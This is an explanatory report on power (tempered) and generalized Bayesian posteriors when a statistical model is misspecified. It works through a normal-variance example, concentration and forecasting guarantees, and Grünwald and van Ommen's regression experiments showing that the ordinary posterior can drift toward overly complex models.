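# Tempered and generalized Bayesian posteriors when the model is wrong

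## What it means to raise a likelihood to a power when the model is wrong

Bayesian inference uses data to revise beliefs about unknown quantities. It starts from a statistical model, a family of probability distributions that might describe how the data arose, and shifts belief towards the members that fit the data well. The standard rule for doing this assumes that some member of the family generated the data. A power posterior, or tempered posterior, modifies the rule with an exponent that makes the data count for more or less. Statisticians use it mainly when they suspect that every member of the family is wrong. Researchers who study neural networks use the same formula to measure how complex a trained network is.

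### Priors, likelihoods and log loss

A parameter θ labels the members of the model. The prior π(θ) is a probability distribution over these labels and records how plausible each one was before any data came in. The likelihood is the probability, or probability density, that member θ assigns to the data actually observed. For independent observations x₁, …, xₙ it is the product of the terms p(xᵢ | θ). Bayes' rule multiplies prior and likelihood and rescales the result:

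$$\pi(\theta \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) = \frac{\pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^n p(x_i\mid\theta)}{\int \pi(\theta')\prod_{i=1}^n p(x_i\mid\theta')\,d\theta'}$$

The left-hand side is the posterior, the revised distribution over θ. The denominator is the marginal likelihood, the average of the likelihood weighted by the prior. It makes the posterior integrate to one. Its negative logarithm, called the free energy, is also used as a score for comparing models.

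The likelihood can be restated as a penalty called the log loss, which for θ on an observation x is −log p(x | θ). A parameter value that assigned probability 0.5 to the observed outcome has a loss of about 0.69, and one that assigned it probability 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. The sum of these losses over the data set is minus the log likelihood, so a parameter value's posterior weight falls exponentially as its total log loss rises.

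For future data the relevant quantity is the expected log loss L(θ), the average over the true distribution q. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, splits it into two parts:

$$L(\theta) = S + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta) = \int q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x\mid\theta)}\,dx$$

S is the entropy of q, which is the average log loss of a forecaster who knew q. The remainder is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to member θ, which is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Since S does not depend on θ, the member with the smallest divergence also predicts best on average under log loss.

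### When no member of the model is true

A model is misspecified, or what Watanabe calls unrealizable, when none of its members is the distribution that generated the data. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, argues that likelihoods are almost never exact in practice, and that more data reduce the influence of the prior but generally do not correct a wrong likelihood. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, writes that anyone who specifies a model and a prior should be aware that both are "only fictional candidates".

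A misspecified model can still have a best member, the KL-optimal distribution, which has the smallest KL divergence from the truth and therefore the lowest expected log loss. Under regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates around this distribution's parameter, θ₀, as data accumulate, but how useful θ₀ is depends on the problem. It is useful in linear regression, where *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) shows that the KL-optimal parameters also give the lowest expected squared error, and that the KL-optimal noise variance equals that error. But log loss grows without limit as the predicted density goes to zero, so, as Jewson stresses, a few outliers or a small change in the tails of the model can change θ₀ substantially.

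A posterior with a sensible centre can still have the wrong width. With many observations, the posterior is approximately normal, and its width depends on the curvature of the expected log loss at θ₀, or how steeply the loss rises as θ moves away. How much the estimate would vary from one data set to the next also depends on how much the gradient of the log loss varies across observations. The posterior width matches this variation in the estimate when the model is correct. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, warn that when the model is wrong, a nominal 95% interval may contain θ₀ far less than 95% of the time. Raising the likelihood to a power multiplies every log loss by the same constant, so it can rescale the width but does not change θ₀.

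Most neural networks are statistical models in the strict sense, so all of this applies to them. *Structural Inference* (2025), a study of small language models, writes such a network as a conditional distribution over the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the preceding text, with the weights as θ and average log loss as the training objective. There are several reasons to expect that no setting of the weights reproduces the truth. A network of fixed size can represent only some functions. *Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with wifi Ensembles* (2025) notes that a fixed, finite-width network trained to estimate a ratio of densities is generically unable to express the true ratio, and the same reasoning applies to networks that estimate other functions. The likelihood also includes assumptions about how the data reached the training set. *Structural Inference* assumes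 independent draws, but passages cut from one document share a topic and an author. In image classification, according to *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020), careful curation makes each benchmark label almost certain to be correct, which the usual likelihood ignores. Data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of each image, is a further complication, and *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) treats the proper Bayesian account of those copies as an open problem. A large network may still come very close to q, but the model is misspecified unless it contains q exactly, and how much a small mismatch matters is a separate question.

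### The power posterior

The power posterior keeps the prior and the likelihood and adds one number, η:

$$\pi_\eta(\theta \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) \;\propto\; \pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^n p(x_i\mid\theta)^{\eta} \;=\; \pi(\theta)\exp\Big\{-\eta\sum_{i=1}^n \big[-\log p(x_i\mid\theta)\big]\Big\}$$

At η = 0 the posterior equals the prior, however much data there is. At η = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule. Values in between give a more spread-out posterior than Bayes' rule, and values above 1 give a more concentrated one. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) proves that, under its conditions, the posterior collapses to a single point, the maximum likelihood estimate, if η goes to infinity.

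Suppose the data are 10,000 times as probable under θ₁ as under θ₂. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by 10,000. With η = 0.25 the multiplier is the fourth root, which is 10, and with η = 2 it is the square, which is 100 million. The data favour θ₁ in each case, but the exponent determines how strongly. *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model* (2017) points out that too high a power understates the remaining uncertainty and too low a power overstates it.

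Raising the likelihood to the power η = 2 has the same effect as entering every observation twice. More generally, *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015) interprets the power as changing the sample size from n to nη, the effective sample size. In many textbook models, the prior has the same mathematical form as the likelihood and carries the weight of ν imaginary observations. The ordinary posterior then carries the weight of ν + n observations, and the power posterior carries the weight of ν + nη.

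A power posterior is the ordinary posterior of a neighbouring model only in special cases, because a density raised to a power is usually no longer a density. For instance, the square roots of a classifier's class probabilities do not sum to one. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) nevertheless defends tempering as a practical way to express assumptions about label noise that the standard classification likelihood leaves out.

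### Names and symbols

The literature has many names for a few formulas. Ray and colleagues treat "power posterior", "fractional posterior" and "α-posterior" as synonyms, and *Combining experimental and observational data through a power likelihood* (2023) lists "power prior", "data-modified prior" and "power likelihood" from older papers. "Gibbs" and "generalized" are used less consistently. Wu and Martin reserve "Gibbs posterior" for the case where a loss function replaces the negative log likelihood, as this report does from here on. Grünwald and van Ommen use "generalized posterior" both for that case and for an ordinary likelihood raised to a power, while *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate* (2026) applies "generalised (or Gibbs)" to an ordinary likelihood raised to a power.

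The term "temperature" is even more confusing, because papers define it in opposite ways. In *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026), the exponent is 1/T, as in physics, so η = 0.25 corresponds to a temperature of 4 and "cold" means an exponent above 1. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) calls the exponent itself the temperature, which reverses hot and cold. Some papers on neural networks raise both the prior and the likelihood to the power, which usually amounts to tempering the likelihood and changing the prior.

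This report writes the exponent as η, the learning rate, when it expresses how far data should move belief, and as β, the inverse temperature, when a researcher sets it to measure or sample something. (An optimizer's step size is also called the learning rate, but it is unrelated.) The formula is the same in both cases, but the reasons for choosing a value differ, and using two letters helps keep those reasons separate. *Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) uses the two names interchangeably, which is algebraically correct. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which estimates the complexity of transformer networks, samples their weights from a distribution with exponent β. For that distribution it cites a 2016 paper by Bissiri, Holmes and Walker that is also a standard reference for η.

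### A running example

Suppose that under the model each observation is normal with unknown mean θ and variance 1, but the observations are actually normal with mean μ and variance 4. There are n = 100 observations, and the prior on θ is so wide that it hardly affects the posterior. Wu and Martin work through the general version of this case.

The model is misspecified, since every member has variance 1. Its expected log loss is

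$$L(\theta) = \tfrac12\log(2\pi) + \tfrac12\big[4 + (\theta-\mu)^2\big]$$

which is smallest at θ = μ. The KL-optimal distribution therefore has the right mean and the wrong variance, and its divergence from the truth is about 0.81 per observation. No exponent can reduce that figure.

With a wide prior, the power posterior is normal, centred on the sample mean, with variance 1/(nη). At η = 1 its standard deviation is 0.1. But the sample mean of 100 observations with variance 4 has standard deviation 2/√100 = 0.2, so the ordinary posterior is half as wide as it should be, and its 95% interval contains μ only about 67% of the time. At η = 0.25 the posterior variance is 1/25, the same as 25 observations would give at η = 1. The standard deviation is then 0.2, and the 95% interval contains μ about 95% of the time. This η is the ratio of the assumed variance to the true one, and it gives the same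 posterior as a model with the correct variance of 4.

The tempered posterior at η = 0.25 has the width appropriate to 25 observations under the model, but its centre is computed from all 100. Discarding 75 observations and using η = 1 would also give a posterior standard deviation of 0.2, but the mean of the remaining 25 would vary with standard deviation 0.4, and coverage would return to 67%. Effective sample size therefore describes how much weight the data get relative to the prior, not how many observations were used. With a wide prior, changing this weight affects only the posterior's width. If the prior carried the weight of 25 observations, lowering η from 1 to 0.25 would also reduce the data's weight in the posterior mean from 80% to 50%.

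In this example, tempering corrects the stated uncertainty about the mean but barely changes the forecast. The prediction for the next observation averages the model's own densities over the posterior, and its variance is 1.01 at η = 1 and 1.04 at η = 0.25, against a true variance of 4. The correction also required knowing the true variance, which could have been put directly into the model. In general, a single exponent can't correct the uncertainty about every parameter. If we add a second, independent measurement whose true variance really is 1, the first mean needs η = 0.25 while the second needs η = 1. *Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* shows that a single exponent can match the whole pattern of uncertainty only if the variability of the gradients is proportional to the curvature of the loss.

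The example also shows how easily the two exponents can be confused. Watanabe sets β = 1/log n to calculate the free energy. At n = 100, this β is about 0.22, which happens to be close to the η of 0.25 that gives the interval correct coverage. At n = 10,000, β falls to about 0.11, but the η that gives correct coverage is still 0.25 because the ratio of the variances has not changed.

Miller and Dunson list other purposes that powers had served before their paper, including faster sampling, discounting historical data and proving consistency. Most of these have nothing to do with a wrong model, which raises the questions of what the exponent on the likelihood is for and whether a value chosen for one purpose is justified for another. Researchers describe the complexity of neural networks by the learning coefficient, the exponent at which the prior volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks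 as the tolerated excess loss shrinks, and they estimate it by sampling from a power posterior. Whether tempering makes such claims about complexity any easier to defend when the network is misspecified depends on the answers to these questions.

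## The case for keeping the ordinary posterior

Bayes' rule with η = 1 keeps much of its value when the model is wrong. Under suitable conditions the posterior still concentrates on the KL-optimal distribution as data accumulate. Its forecasts are on average nearly as good as those of the best member of the model, and sometimes better. Anyone who proposes another exponent therefore has to say what it would improve.

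### Where the posterior settles

Even when the model is wrong, the ordinary posterior increasingly favors the best parameter θ₀ over a worse parameter θ as observations accumulate. Each observation shifts the log posterior odds between them by the difference in their log losses, which averages L(θ) − L(θ₀). After n observations, the odds on θ have therefore fallen roughly like exp{−n[L(θ) − L(θ₀)]}. If θ's average log loss is 0.05 nats higher than θ₀'s (a nat is the unit of log loss under natural logarithms), 1,000 observations reduce its odds by a factor of about e⁵⁰.

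For a model with finitely many members and a single best one, this is essentially the whole proof. The proof is harder for an infinite model, because some of its infinitely many poor members may fit the data by luck. Jewson credits Berk (1966) and later work with showing that the posterior of a misspecified model concentrates at the KL-optimal parameter. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove a version for models with infinitely many parameters.

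Their theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, that the model's best member, θ₀, has finite divergence from that distribution, and that the ratio p(x | θ)/p(x | θ₀) has a finite average under the truth for every θ. It also has two main conditions. First, the prior must give positive probability to the members close to θ₀, meaning those whose log loss differs little from that of θ₀, both on average and in mean square. Second, the model must not be too rich. A limited number of sets must cover the members at any given distance from θ₀, and a statistical test must be able to tell each set apart from θ₀. The posterior probability of everything beyond a fixed distance from θ₀ then goes to zero.

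The condition on richness is stricter than it looks because the covering sets must be convex, so they contain every mixture of their members, including mixtures outside the model. For each distribution p in a set, the average of [p(x)/p(x | θ₀)]^α under the true distribution must fall below 1 by a fixed margin for some α between 0 and 1. A mixture with a lower expected log loss than θ₀ fails this requirement, because its average exceeds 1 for every such α. The sets must therefore be small enough to exclude these mixtures, yet few enough to satisfy the theorem. This difficulty disappears when the model is correct, since no mixture then has a lower expected log loss than θ₀.

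One of Kleijn and van der Vaart's applications supports everyday practice by showing that a Bayesian regression that assumes normal errors can still recover the regression function when the errors are not normal.

For models with finitely many parameters, the same two statisticians proved in 2012 that the posterior also approaches a normal shape around θ₀. According to *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019), their conditions for independent data include a smooth likelihood, an expected log loss that is approximately quadratic near θ₀, and tests that separate θ₀ from distant parameters. The curvature at θ₀ must also be non-singular, which rules out singular models such as neural networks. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, drops the technical smoothness assumptions when the log likelihood and the log prior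 are both concave. The posterior can still have the wrong width. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, notes that its variance no longer matches the lowest variance an unbiased estimator could have.

De Blasi and Walker proved another concentration theorem in 2013. Grünwald and van Ommen describe its condition as one of the weakest known to guarantee consistency under misspecification.

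### A guarantee for forecasts

The Bayesian predictive p̄ forecasts each observation by averaging the model's densities over the posterior from the earlier observations. A bound on its log loss, which Grünwald and van Ommen trace in essence to Barron (1998), needs far weaker conditions than the concentration theorems. The derivation starts from the fact that, under Bayes' rule, the successive forecasts multiply to the marginal likelihood:

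$$\prod_{i=1}^n \bar p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) = \int \pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^n p(x_i\mid\theta)\,d\theta$$

The total log loss of the forecasts is therefore the free energy. Now let A_ε be the set of parameters whose expected log loss is within ε of L(θ₀), and let Π(A_ε) be its prior probability. Leaving out every θ outside A_ε can only make the integral smaller. What remains is Π(A_ε) times an average likelihood, and by Jensen's inequality the negative logarithm of an average is at most the average of the negative logarithms. Taking expectations over the data and dividing by n gives

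$$\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^n -\log \bar p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big] - L(\theta_0) \;\le\; \varepsilon + \frac1n\log\frac{1}{\Pi(A_\varepsilon)}$$

In a regular model with d parameters, Π(A_ε) shrinks in proportion to ε^(d/2), so setting ε = 1/n gives a bound of (d/2)(log n)/n plus a term of order 1/n. In a singular model, the learning coefficient λ replaces d/2. The argument assumes independent data from a fixed distribution and some prior probability near θ₀, but the model can be arbitrarily rich. In the running example, with one parameter and 100 observations, the leading term is 0.023 nats per observation, while even the best member of the model is 0.81 nats from the truth.

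This derivation also favours η = 1, because the product of a power posterior's forecasts is not generally a marginal likelihood for other values of η. For η below 1, a further use of Jensen's inequality gives the same bound with the prior-probability term divided by η, so η = 0.25 makes that term four times as large. For η above 1, the argument gives no bound. Bayes' rule therefore has the strongest guarantee that this method of proof can provide, although a weaker guarantee need not mean a worse forecast.

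### How a mixture can beat every member

The bound limits how much worse than the best member the forecasts can be, and they may also be better. Suppose a coin is fair and the model contains only two members, with probabilities of heads 0.2 and 0.8. Each has the same divergence from the truth:

$$\tfrac12\log\frac{0.5}{0.2} + \tfrac12\log\frac{0.5}{0.8} \approx 0.223 \text{ nats}$$

An equal mixture of the two predicts heads with the correct probability, 0.5, so its divergence is zero. The two members' errors cancel because they are in opposite directions. More generally, because −log is convex, a mixture's expected log loss is never above the average loss of its components, and it is lower when their predictions differ. A mixture can beat the best member only if it lies outside the model, which cannot happen in a convex model because it contains all mixtures of its members.

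Bayes' rule does not keep the two coins at equal weight, however. Each head multiplies the odds on the 0.8 coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails differ by about 8 on average, and a difference of 8 puts the odds at about 65,000 to 1 in favour of one coin. The favoured coin can change as the tosses continue. Over those 100 tosses, the Bayesian forecasts beat either coin by 4.9 nats on average, whereas a constant forecast of 0.5 would beat it by 22.3. The Bayesian gain grows only like √n, so the gain per toss tends to zero. A smaller exponent η would keep the weights nearly equal for longer, but any fixed η above zero eventually leads to the same swings.

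Both coins are KL-optimal, so a theorem can guarantee only that the posterior concentrates on the pair. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove a result of this kind for models with tied optima. Their example fits normal distributions with means of at least 1 or at most −1 to data with mean zero, a situation they consider somewhat artificial.

### How little the exponent changes forecasts

Mildner (2026), in *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces*, shows that when the ordinary and tempered posteriors are both consistent, they accumulate at the same distributions. In that case, tempering does not move the posterior to a better member of the model, which would have been a strong reason to use it. The result holds under misspecification, and even if the exponent shrinks towards zero, provided it does so slowly enough for the effective sample size to keep growing.

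*Predictive performance of power posteriors* (by McLatchie, Fong, Frazier and Knoblauch) proves a corresponding result for forecasts. As n grows, the predictive distributions for all η in a fixed range, bounded away from zero and infinity, approach the forecast made by plugging in the maximum likelihood estimate. That estimate does not depend on η, so for large n the choice of η hardly affects the forecasts. The result assumes that the posterior concentrates, but not that the model is correct.

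In the running example, lowering η from 1 to 0.25 reduces the expected log loss of the next forecast by about 0.043 nats at n = 100, but by only about 0.00045 nats at n = 10,000. Most of the 0.81-nat divergence remains in both cases.

McLatchie and his co-authors found the same pattern in simulations with wrong models. In one, they fitted a normal model to data from a heavier-tailed Student-t distribution. As the sample grew, the effect of tempering vanished, while the distance between forecast and truth levelled off above zero. In another, they fitted a regression with five coefficients to data in which half of the outcomes came from a narrow distribution around zero, unrelated to the predictors. They also tried to choose the exponent by cross-validation, which scores forecasts on held-out observations. With a simple normal model and small samples, this usually gave a value of zero or infinity.

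A small exponent can nonetheless improve forecasts considerably when the prior is very good and data are scarce. In an experiment with binary data, the exponent still mattered in some data sets of 100 observations. The theorem also does not cover rules that shrink η in proportion to 1/n, because the effective sample size then stays bounded and the posterior never concentrates. Bayesian neural networks never meet the theorem's assumptions, so the result is at most suggestive for them.

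Lowering the exponent can also do harm. In one experiment in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate*, regressions with 80 observations and η = 0.1 produced 90% predictive intervals that covered 97–99% of outcomes. These intervals were 1.5 to 1.9 times wider than those at η = 1. Coverage at η = 1 stayed close to 90% on well-specified, heavy-tailed and contaminated data. An exponent of 0.1 reduced the effective sample size to 8, which was too small for the large-sample result to apply.

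### Improving the model instead

If the exponent changes neither the limit of the posterior nor, in large samples, its forecasts, the obvious alternative is to improve the model. In the running example, the modeller could treat the variance as unknown. The model would then contain the truth, and with enough data both the interval and the forecast would be right. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* makes the general point that tempering cannot repair badly calibrated forecasts when the best member of the model is badly calibrated.

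Unequal noise is a more realistic case. Grünwald and van Ommen simulated regression data in which about half the observations had normal noise and the rest lay at a single point with no noise. Their model assumed constant noise variance, and the ordinary posterior came to favour increasingly complex regressions. When they changed the data slightly to make the noise equal, ordinary Bayes performed excellently. This suggests letting the variance depend on the input and keeping the ordinary posterior (η = 1), although the experiment did not test that remedy directly because it changed the data rather than the model.

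Another way to expand a model is to add all mixtures of its members. In the coin example, this means allowing every bias between 0.2 and 0.8, which brings the fair coin into the model. The expanded model is convex, and Kleijn and van der Vaart show that convexity also simplifies the conditions for concentration: the best member is unique, the required ratios have finite averages, and a more standard measure of richness suffices. For a model made of mixtures of normal distributions, they show that under their conditions the posterior approaches the best mixture at a rate of log n/√n, even when the truth is not such a mixture.

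Jewson accepts that a better model would remove many of the problems, but points out that a more flexible model may lose useful structure, be harder to interpret or take too long to compute. A more complex model can also still be misspecified.

### The reply to the case for η = 1

The concentration theorems require substantially stronger conditions under misspecification than when the model is correct, and the extra conditions can fail in ordinary problems. Grünwald and van Ommen found that their regression did not satisfy De Blasi and Walker's condition. The results on tempering do not establish concentration, because they assume it. Mildner points out that the conditions may fail at η = 1 and still hold at some smaller exponent, in which case only the tempered posterior is guaranteed to concentrate at θ₀.

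Barron's bound does not guarantee that the posterior concentrates near θ₀ either. It limits the average excess loss of the forecasts, and that excess can be negative when poor members of the model combine into a good mixture, as the coins do. In a rich enough model, the posterior may therefore stay on members far from θ₀ while its forecasts satisfy the bound. According to Grünwald and van Ommen, this is the only way the posterior can fail to concentrate when the data are independent and the prior puts enough probability near θ₀. They add that a low log loss no longer ensures a low squared error in that case, because the link between the two in linear regression holds for single members of the model but not for their mixtures.

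This failure does little harm to someone who needs only forecasts with a low log loss. It matters much more to anyone who interprets the parameters. That includes anyone estimating a trained network's complexity, because the estimate describes the parameters around one solution.

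## Grünwald's evidence that the ordinary posterior can favour ever more complex models

Grünwald and van Ommen simulated regressions with unequal noise, using standard priors and data without outliers. Even so, the posterior came to favour ever larger regressions, and it predicted the outcome much less accurately than a small regression that had been in the model from the start.

### The simulated regressions

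A linear regression predicts an outcome Y as a weighted sum of variables plus normal noise:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{p}\beta_j X_j + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

The noise variance σ² is the same at every input. Grünwald and van Ommen combined a nested series of these regressions, using the first p variables for each p from 0 to 50. Each coefficient had a normal prior with mean zero and variance σ², which carries about as much information as one extra observation per coefficient. The prior on p gave the four-variable regression about 42 times the probability of the 50-variable one. Repeating some of the experiments with a uniform prior on p gave indistinguishable results.

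In the control experiment, the variables were independent and standard normal, and the outcome was 0.1(X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) plus noise of variance 1/40. The model is correct in this case because it contains this rule. In the wrong-model experiment, each observation depended on a fair coin flip. On heads, every variable and the outcome were zero. On tails, the observation followed the four-variable rule with noise variance 1/20. The noise variance still averages 1/40, but it now depends on the input, which no member of the model allows.

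The KL-optimal distribution is the same in both experiments. It has four variables with coefficients of 0.1 and a noise variance of 1/40. Even in the wrong-model experiment, it gives the correct average outcome at every input. The "easy" points at zero lie exactly on the correct regression function.

### What the posterior did

Grünwald and van Ommen averaged three measures over 30 runs: the expected squared error of the predictions, the size of the most probable regression, and overconfidence. They measured overconfidence by dividing the actual expected squared error by the squared error the posterior implied, so a ratio above 1 means the predictions were less accurate than the posterior implied.

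Ordinary Bayes did very well on all three measures when the model was correct, but badly when it was wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen note in *Supplementary material of "Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models"* that its squared error in the wrong-model experiment was about three times that of the KL-optimal distribution until about 100 observations. The most probable regression had far too many variables, and the posterior was overconfident. A smaller exponent did much better on the same data.

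They then raised the maximum from 50 variables to 100. This made no visible difference when the model was correct, but when it was wrong, ordinary Bayes needed a much larger sample to reach the same accuracy. They also tried a single regression that always included all 50 variables. It failed in much the same way, so the problem does not depend on averaging over regressions of different sizes.

Another version used polynomials in one input, with about half the points at the origin. The true average outcome was zero everywhere, so the correct regression had no variables. After 100 observations, the posterior mean curve still followed the noise, though less wildly than the maximum likelihood fit.

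### How bad members make a good forecast

Every member of the model has the same variance at all inputs, but a mixture of members can have a variance that changes with the input. For a given σ², the 50-variable regression predicts a new outcome at input x with variance

$$\sigma^2\,(1 + x\,\Sigma_n x^{\mathsf T}), \qquad \Sigma_n = (I + \mathbf X^{\mathsf T}\mathbf X)^{-1}$$

where the rows of **X** are the inputs observed so far, each with a leading 1 for the intercept. The first term is the noise variance of each member. The second measures how much the members with posterior weight disagree about the average outcome at x.

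At an easy point all the variables are zero, so the prediction depends only on the intercept, which the easy points already observed have determined closely. After 40 observations, about 20 of them easy, the predictive variance there is at most about 1.05σ². The 20 noisy observations can determine at most 20 of the 50 directions in which the other coefficients can vary. The remaining 30 directions keep their prior variance, so the predictive variance at a new noisy input averages at least 31σ². The mixture's variance is therefore small at the noiseless points and large at the noisy ones.

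With only four variables, the members of the mixture can't disagree much, so a single σ² has to fit both kinds of point, and it ends up near 1/40. With 50 variables, σ² can be much smaller, because disagreement among the members adds the extra variance needed at the noisy points. Each regression's marginal likelihood is the product of the densities its successive forecasts assign to the observed outcomes, so the large regression gains posterior probability whenever its mixture forecasts better than the small regression's.

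The following figures illustrate the trade-off. They are exact for the KL-optimal distribution and invented for the mixture, though the invented ones reproduce the experiment's threefold squared error.

| | Easy points | Noisy points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-optimal distribution: variance | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| KL-optimal distribution: squared error | 0 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Mixture: variance | 0.0025 | 0.08 | 0.041 |
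| Mixture: squared error | 0 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Mixture's log loss minus KL-optimal log loss, in nats | −1.15 | +0.52 | −0.32 |

The mixture has the lower log loss, although its squared error is three times as large. It implies a squared error of 0.041, while the actual figure is 0.075. The individual regressions in the mixture have far higher log loss than the mixture itself. A single regression with variance 0.0025 and squared error 0.15 at the noisy points would have an average log loss there of about 28 nats.

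Grünwald and van Ommen scored forecasts from a single regression drawn from the posterior, and forecasts from the posterior's average parameters. Both had very high log loss until about n = 100, after which they were almost as good as the posterior mixture.

Van Ommen's (2015) doctoral thesis, *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified*, describes the same trade-off in the polynomial version. After 50 observations, the selected polynomial had a degree of about 50. Its predictive variance at zero was far below that of the KL-optimal distribution. At other inputs, the variance was on average slightly too small and the mean was wrong, but this added less log loss than was saved at zero.

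This mechanism may also explain why the selected regressions keep growing. About n/2 noisy observations determine up to n/2 directions, so maintaining disagreement among the members takes more variables as n rises. With a maximum of 50 variables, no undetermined directions remain after about n = 100, which is when single members' forecasts recovered. With 100 variables, some would remain until about n = 200, which fits the later recovery in that experiment.

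### Benign and bad misspecification

Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification bad when some mixture of the model's members is closer to the truth in KL divergence than the best single member is, and benign otherwise. A convex model already contains these mixtures, so its misspecification is always benign. Misspecification of other models can be benign or bad, depending on the true distribution.

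A linear regression model with normal noise is not convex, even though averaging the coefficients of two regressions gives another regression. Convexity here requires the average of any two densities in the model to be in the model too. Two normal densities with the same variance and widely separated means average to a density with two peaks, which is not normal. Van Ommen points out that making the model convex would mean allowing the noise to be any mixture of normal distributions, with no limit on the number of components, and he considers this impractical.

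By this definition, the running example is a case of bad misspecification. The true distribution, with variance 4, is a mixture of the model's variance-1 distributions whose means are spread around μ with variance 3. If the true variance were 1/4, the misspecification would be benign, since the model's distributions would already be too wide and mixing them would only widen them. The posterior in the running example still concentrates, because there is only one mean to learn. After 100 observations, the posterior mixture has a variance of only 1.01, far below the true variance of 4. Bad misspecification makes the failure possible, but the posterior must also remain spread over distributions that make different predictions, which happens much more easily with many poorly determined parameters.

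The results of the regressions with a fixed noise variance were consistent with this. Van Ommen argues that the mixture can beat the best member only if the fixed variance is well below the KL-optimal one, because the mixture's variance can never be lower than that of its members. When Grünwald and van Ommen fixed the variance well above the KL-optimal value, ordinary Bayes worked.

### Hypercompression

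Grünwald and van Ommen call it hypercompression when the mixture's total log loss on the observed data is lower than that of the model's KL-optimal distribution. The name comes from information theory, where total log loss is the length of a code for the data, so a lower loss means that the mixture compresses the data further.

A small amount of hypercompression is unremarkable, but a large amount is nearly impossible if the model and prior are right. Suppose that θ comes from the prior and the data come from member θ. The no-hypercompression inequality then holds for every K ≥ 0:

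$$\Pr\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^n -\log \bar p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^n -\log p(x_i\mid\theta) - K\Big\} \;\le\; e^{-K}$$

The proof takes two steps. If the data come from θ, the ratio of the mixture's probability for the whole data set to θ's probability for it has an average of at most 1, because the mixture's probabilities cannot total more than 1. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 reaches e^K with probability at most e^(−K). The same argument applies to any fixed θ, including the KL-optimal one. (In a regression, all these probabilities are conditional on the inputs.)

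In one run of the wrong-model experiment, the mixture led the KL-optimal distribution by more than 30 nats at about n = 90. Under the model, a lead this large has a probability below e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion. The two coins of the previous section also show hypercompression, but the average lead after 100 tosses was only 4.9 nats.

An analyst with real data cannot measure this lead, because doing so requires knowing the KL-optimal distribution. Comparing the mixture with the best-fitting member does not help, since an average of likelihoods cannot exceed the largest of them. The analyst can, however, see when the predictive variance changes sharply with the input even though every member has constant variance. Grünwald and van Ommen treat this as a clear sign that the model needs revising.

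### Slow recovery and the missing proof

Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that their experiments do not prove ordinary Bayes inconsistent. With at most 50 or 100 variables, the posterior eventually concentrates on the KL-optimal distribution, as De Blasi and Walker's theorem implies. The claim of inconsistency concerns a model with infinitely many variables, which no one can simulate. It rests mainly on the comparison between 50 and 100 variables. If recovery takes longer each time the model is extended, it may never happen when the number of variables is unlimited.

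As their second piece of evidence, Grünwald and van Ommen prove that the theorem's main requirement fails with infinitely many variables, for a simplified version with the noise variance fixed at 1. The requirement is, roughly, that small sets of similar distributions cover the model, and that these sets are either finite in number or have prior probabilities that fall fast enough. This is weak evidence because the requirement is sufficient for consistency but not necessary. The same proof shows that a comparable condition in Walker's 2004 theorem for correct models also fails, yet they find no consistency problem when the model is correct.

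*Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2007) proves that ordinary Bayes can fail permanently under misspecification, but for a different problem: predicting class labels using a model with infinitely many parameters. As van Ommen summarizes the result, the posterior puts most of its probability on bad members of the model forever, although which bad members keeps changing. He adds that this, too, is a case of hypercompression. The proof required a much more artificial example than the regression.

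Van Ommen uses the two coins, with heads probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, to show why the number of bad members matters. If the true probability of heads is 0.6, the 0.8 coin is the better member, but about one in ten runs of 50 tosses fails to favour it. If the true probability is 0.8, this almost never happens. So each bad member is more likely to be temporarily ahead when the model is wrong. With two members this soon stops happening, but with infinitely many there may always be another bad member that is temporarily ahead.

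The dispute about the limit makes little practical difference to someone with a few hundred observations, because the squared error was about three times too large at sample sizes common in applied work.

### Whether the example is contrived

Half the observations in the wrong-model experiment are identical and free of noise, and Grünwald and van Ommen themselves call the design "evilly chosen". A plot of the data would have shown the problem at once, so the objection is that any competent analyst would have avoided the failure.

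They answered it in part by varying the design. The failure persisted with normal, uniform, polynomial and trigonometric inputs. It also persisted when the easy points had a little noise of their own, and when they lay elsewhere and the true regression function was not zero, though on a smaller scale. Centring the outcomes made no difference. So the failure does not require points at exactly (0, 0), but the smaller effects suggest that the extreme design accounts for much of its size.

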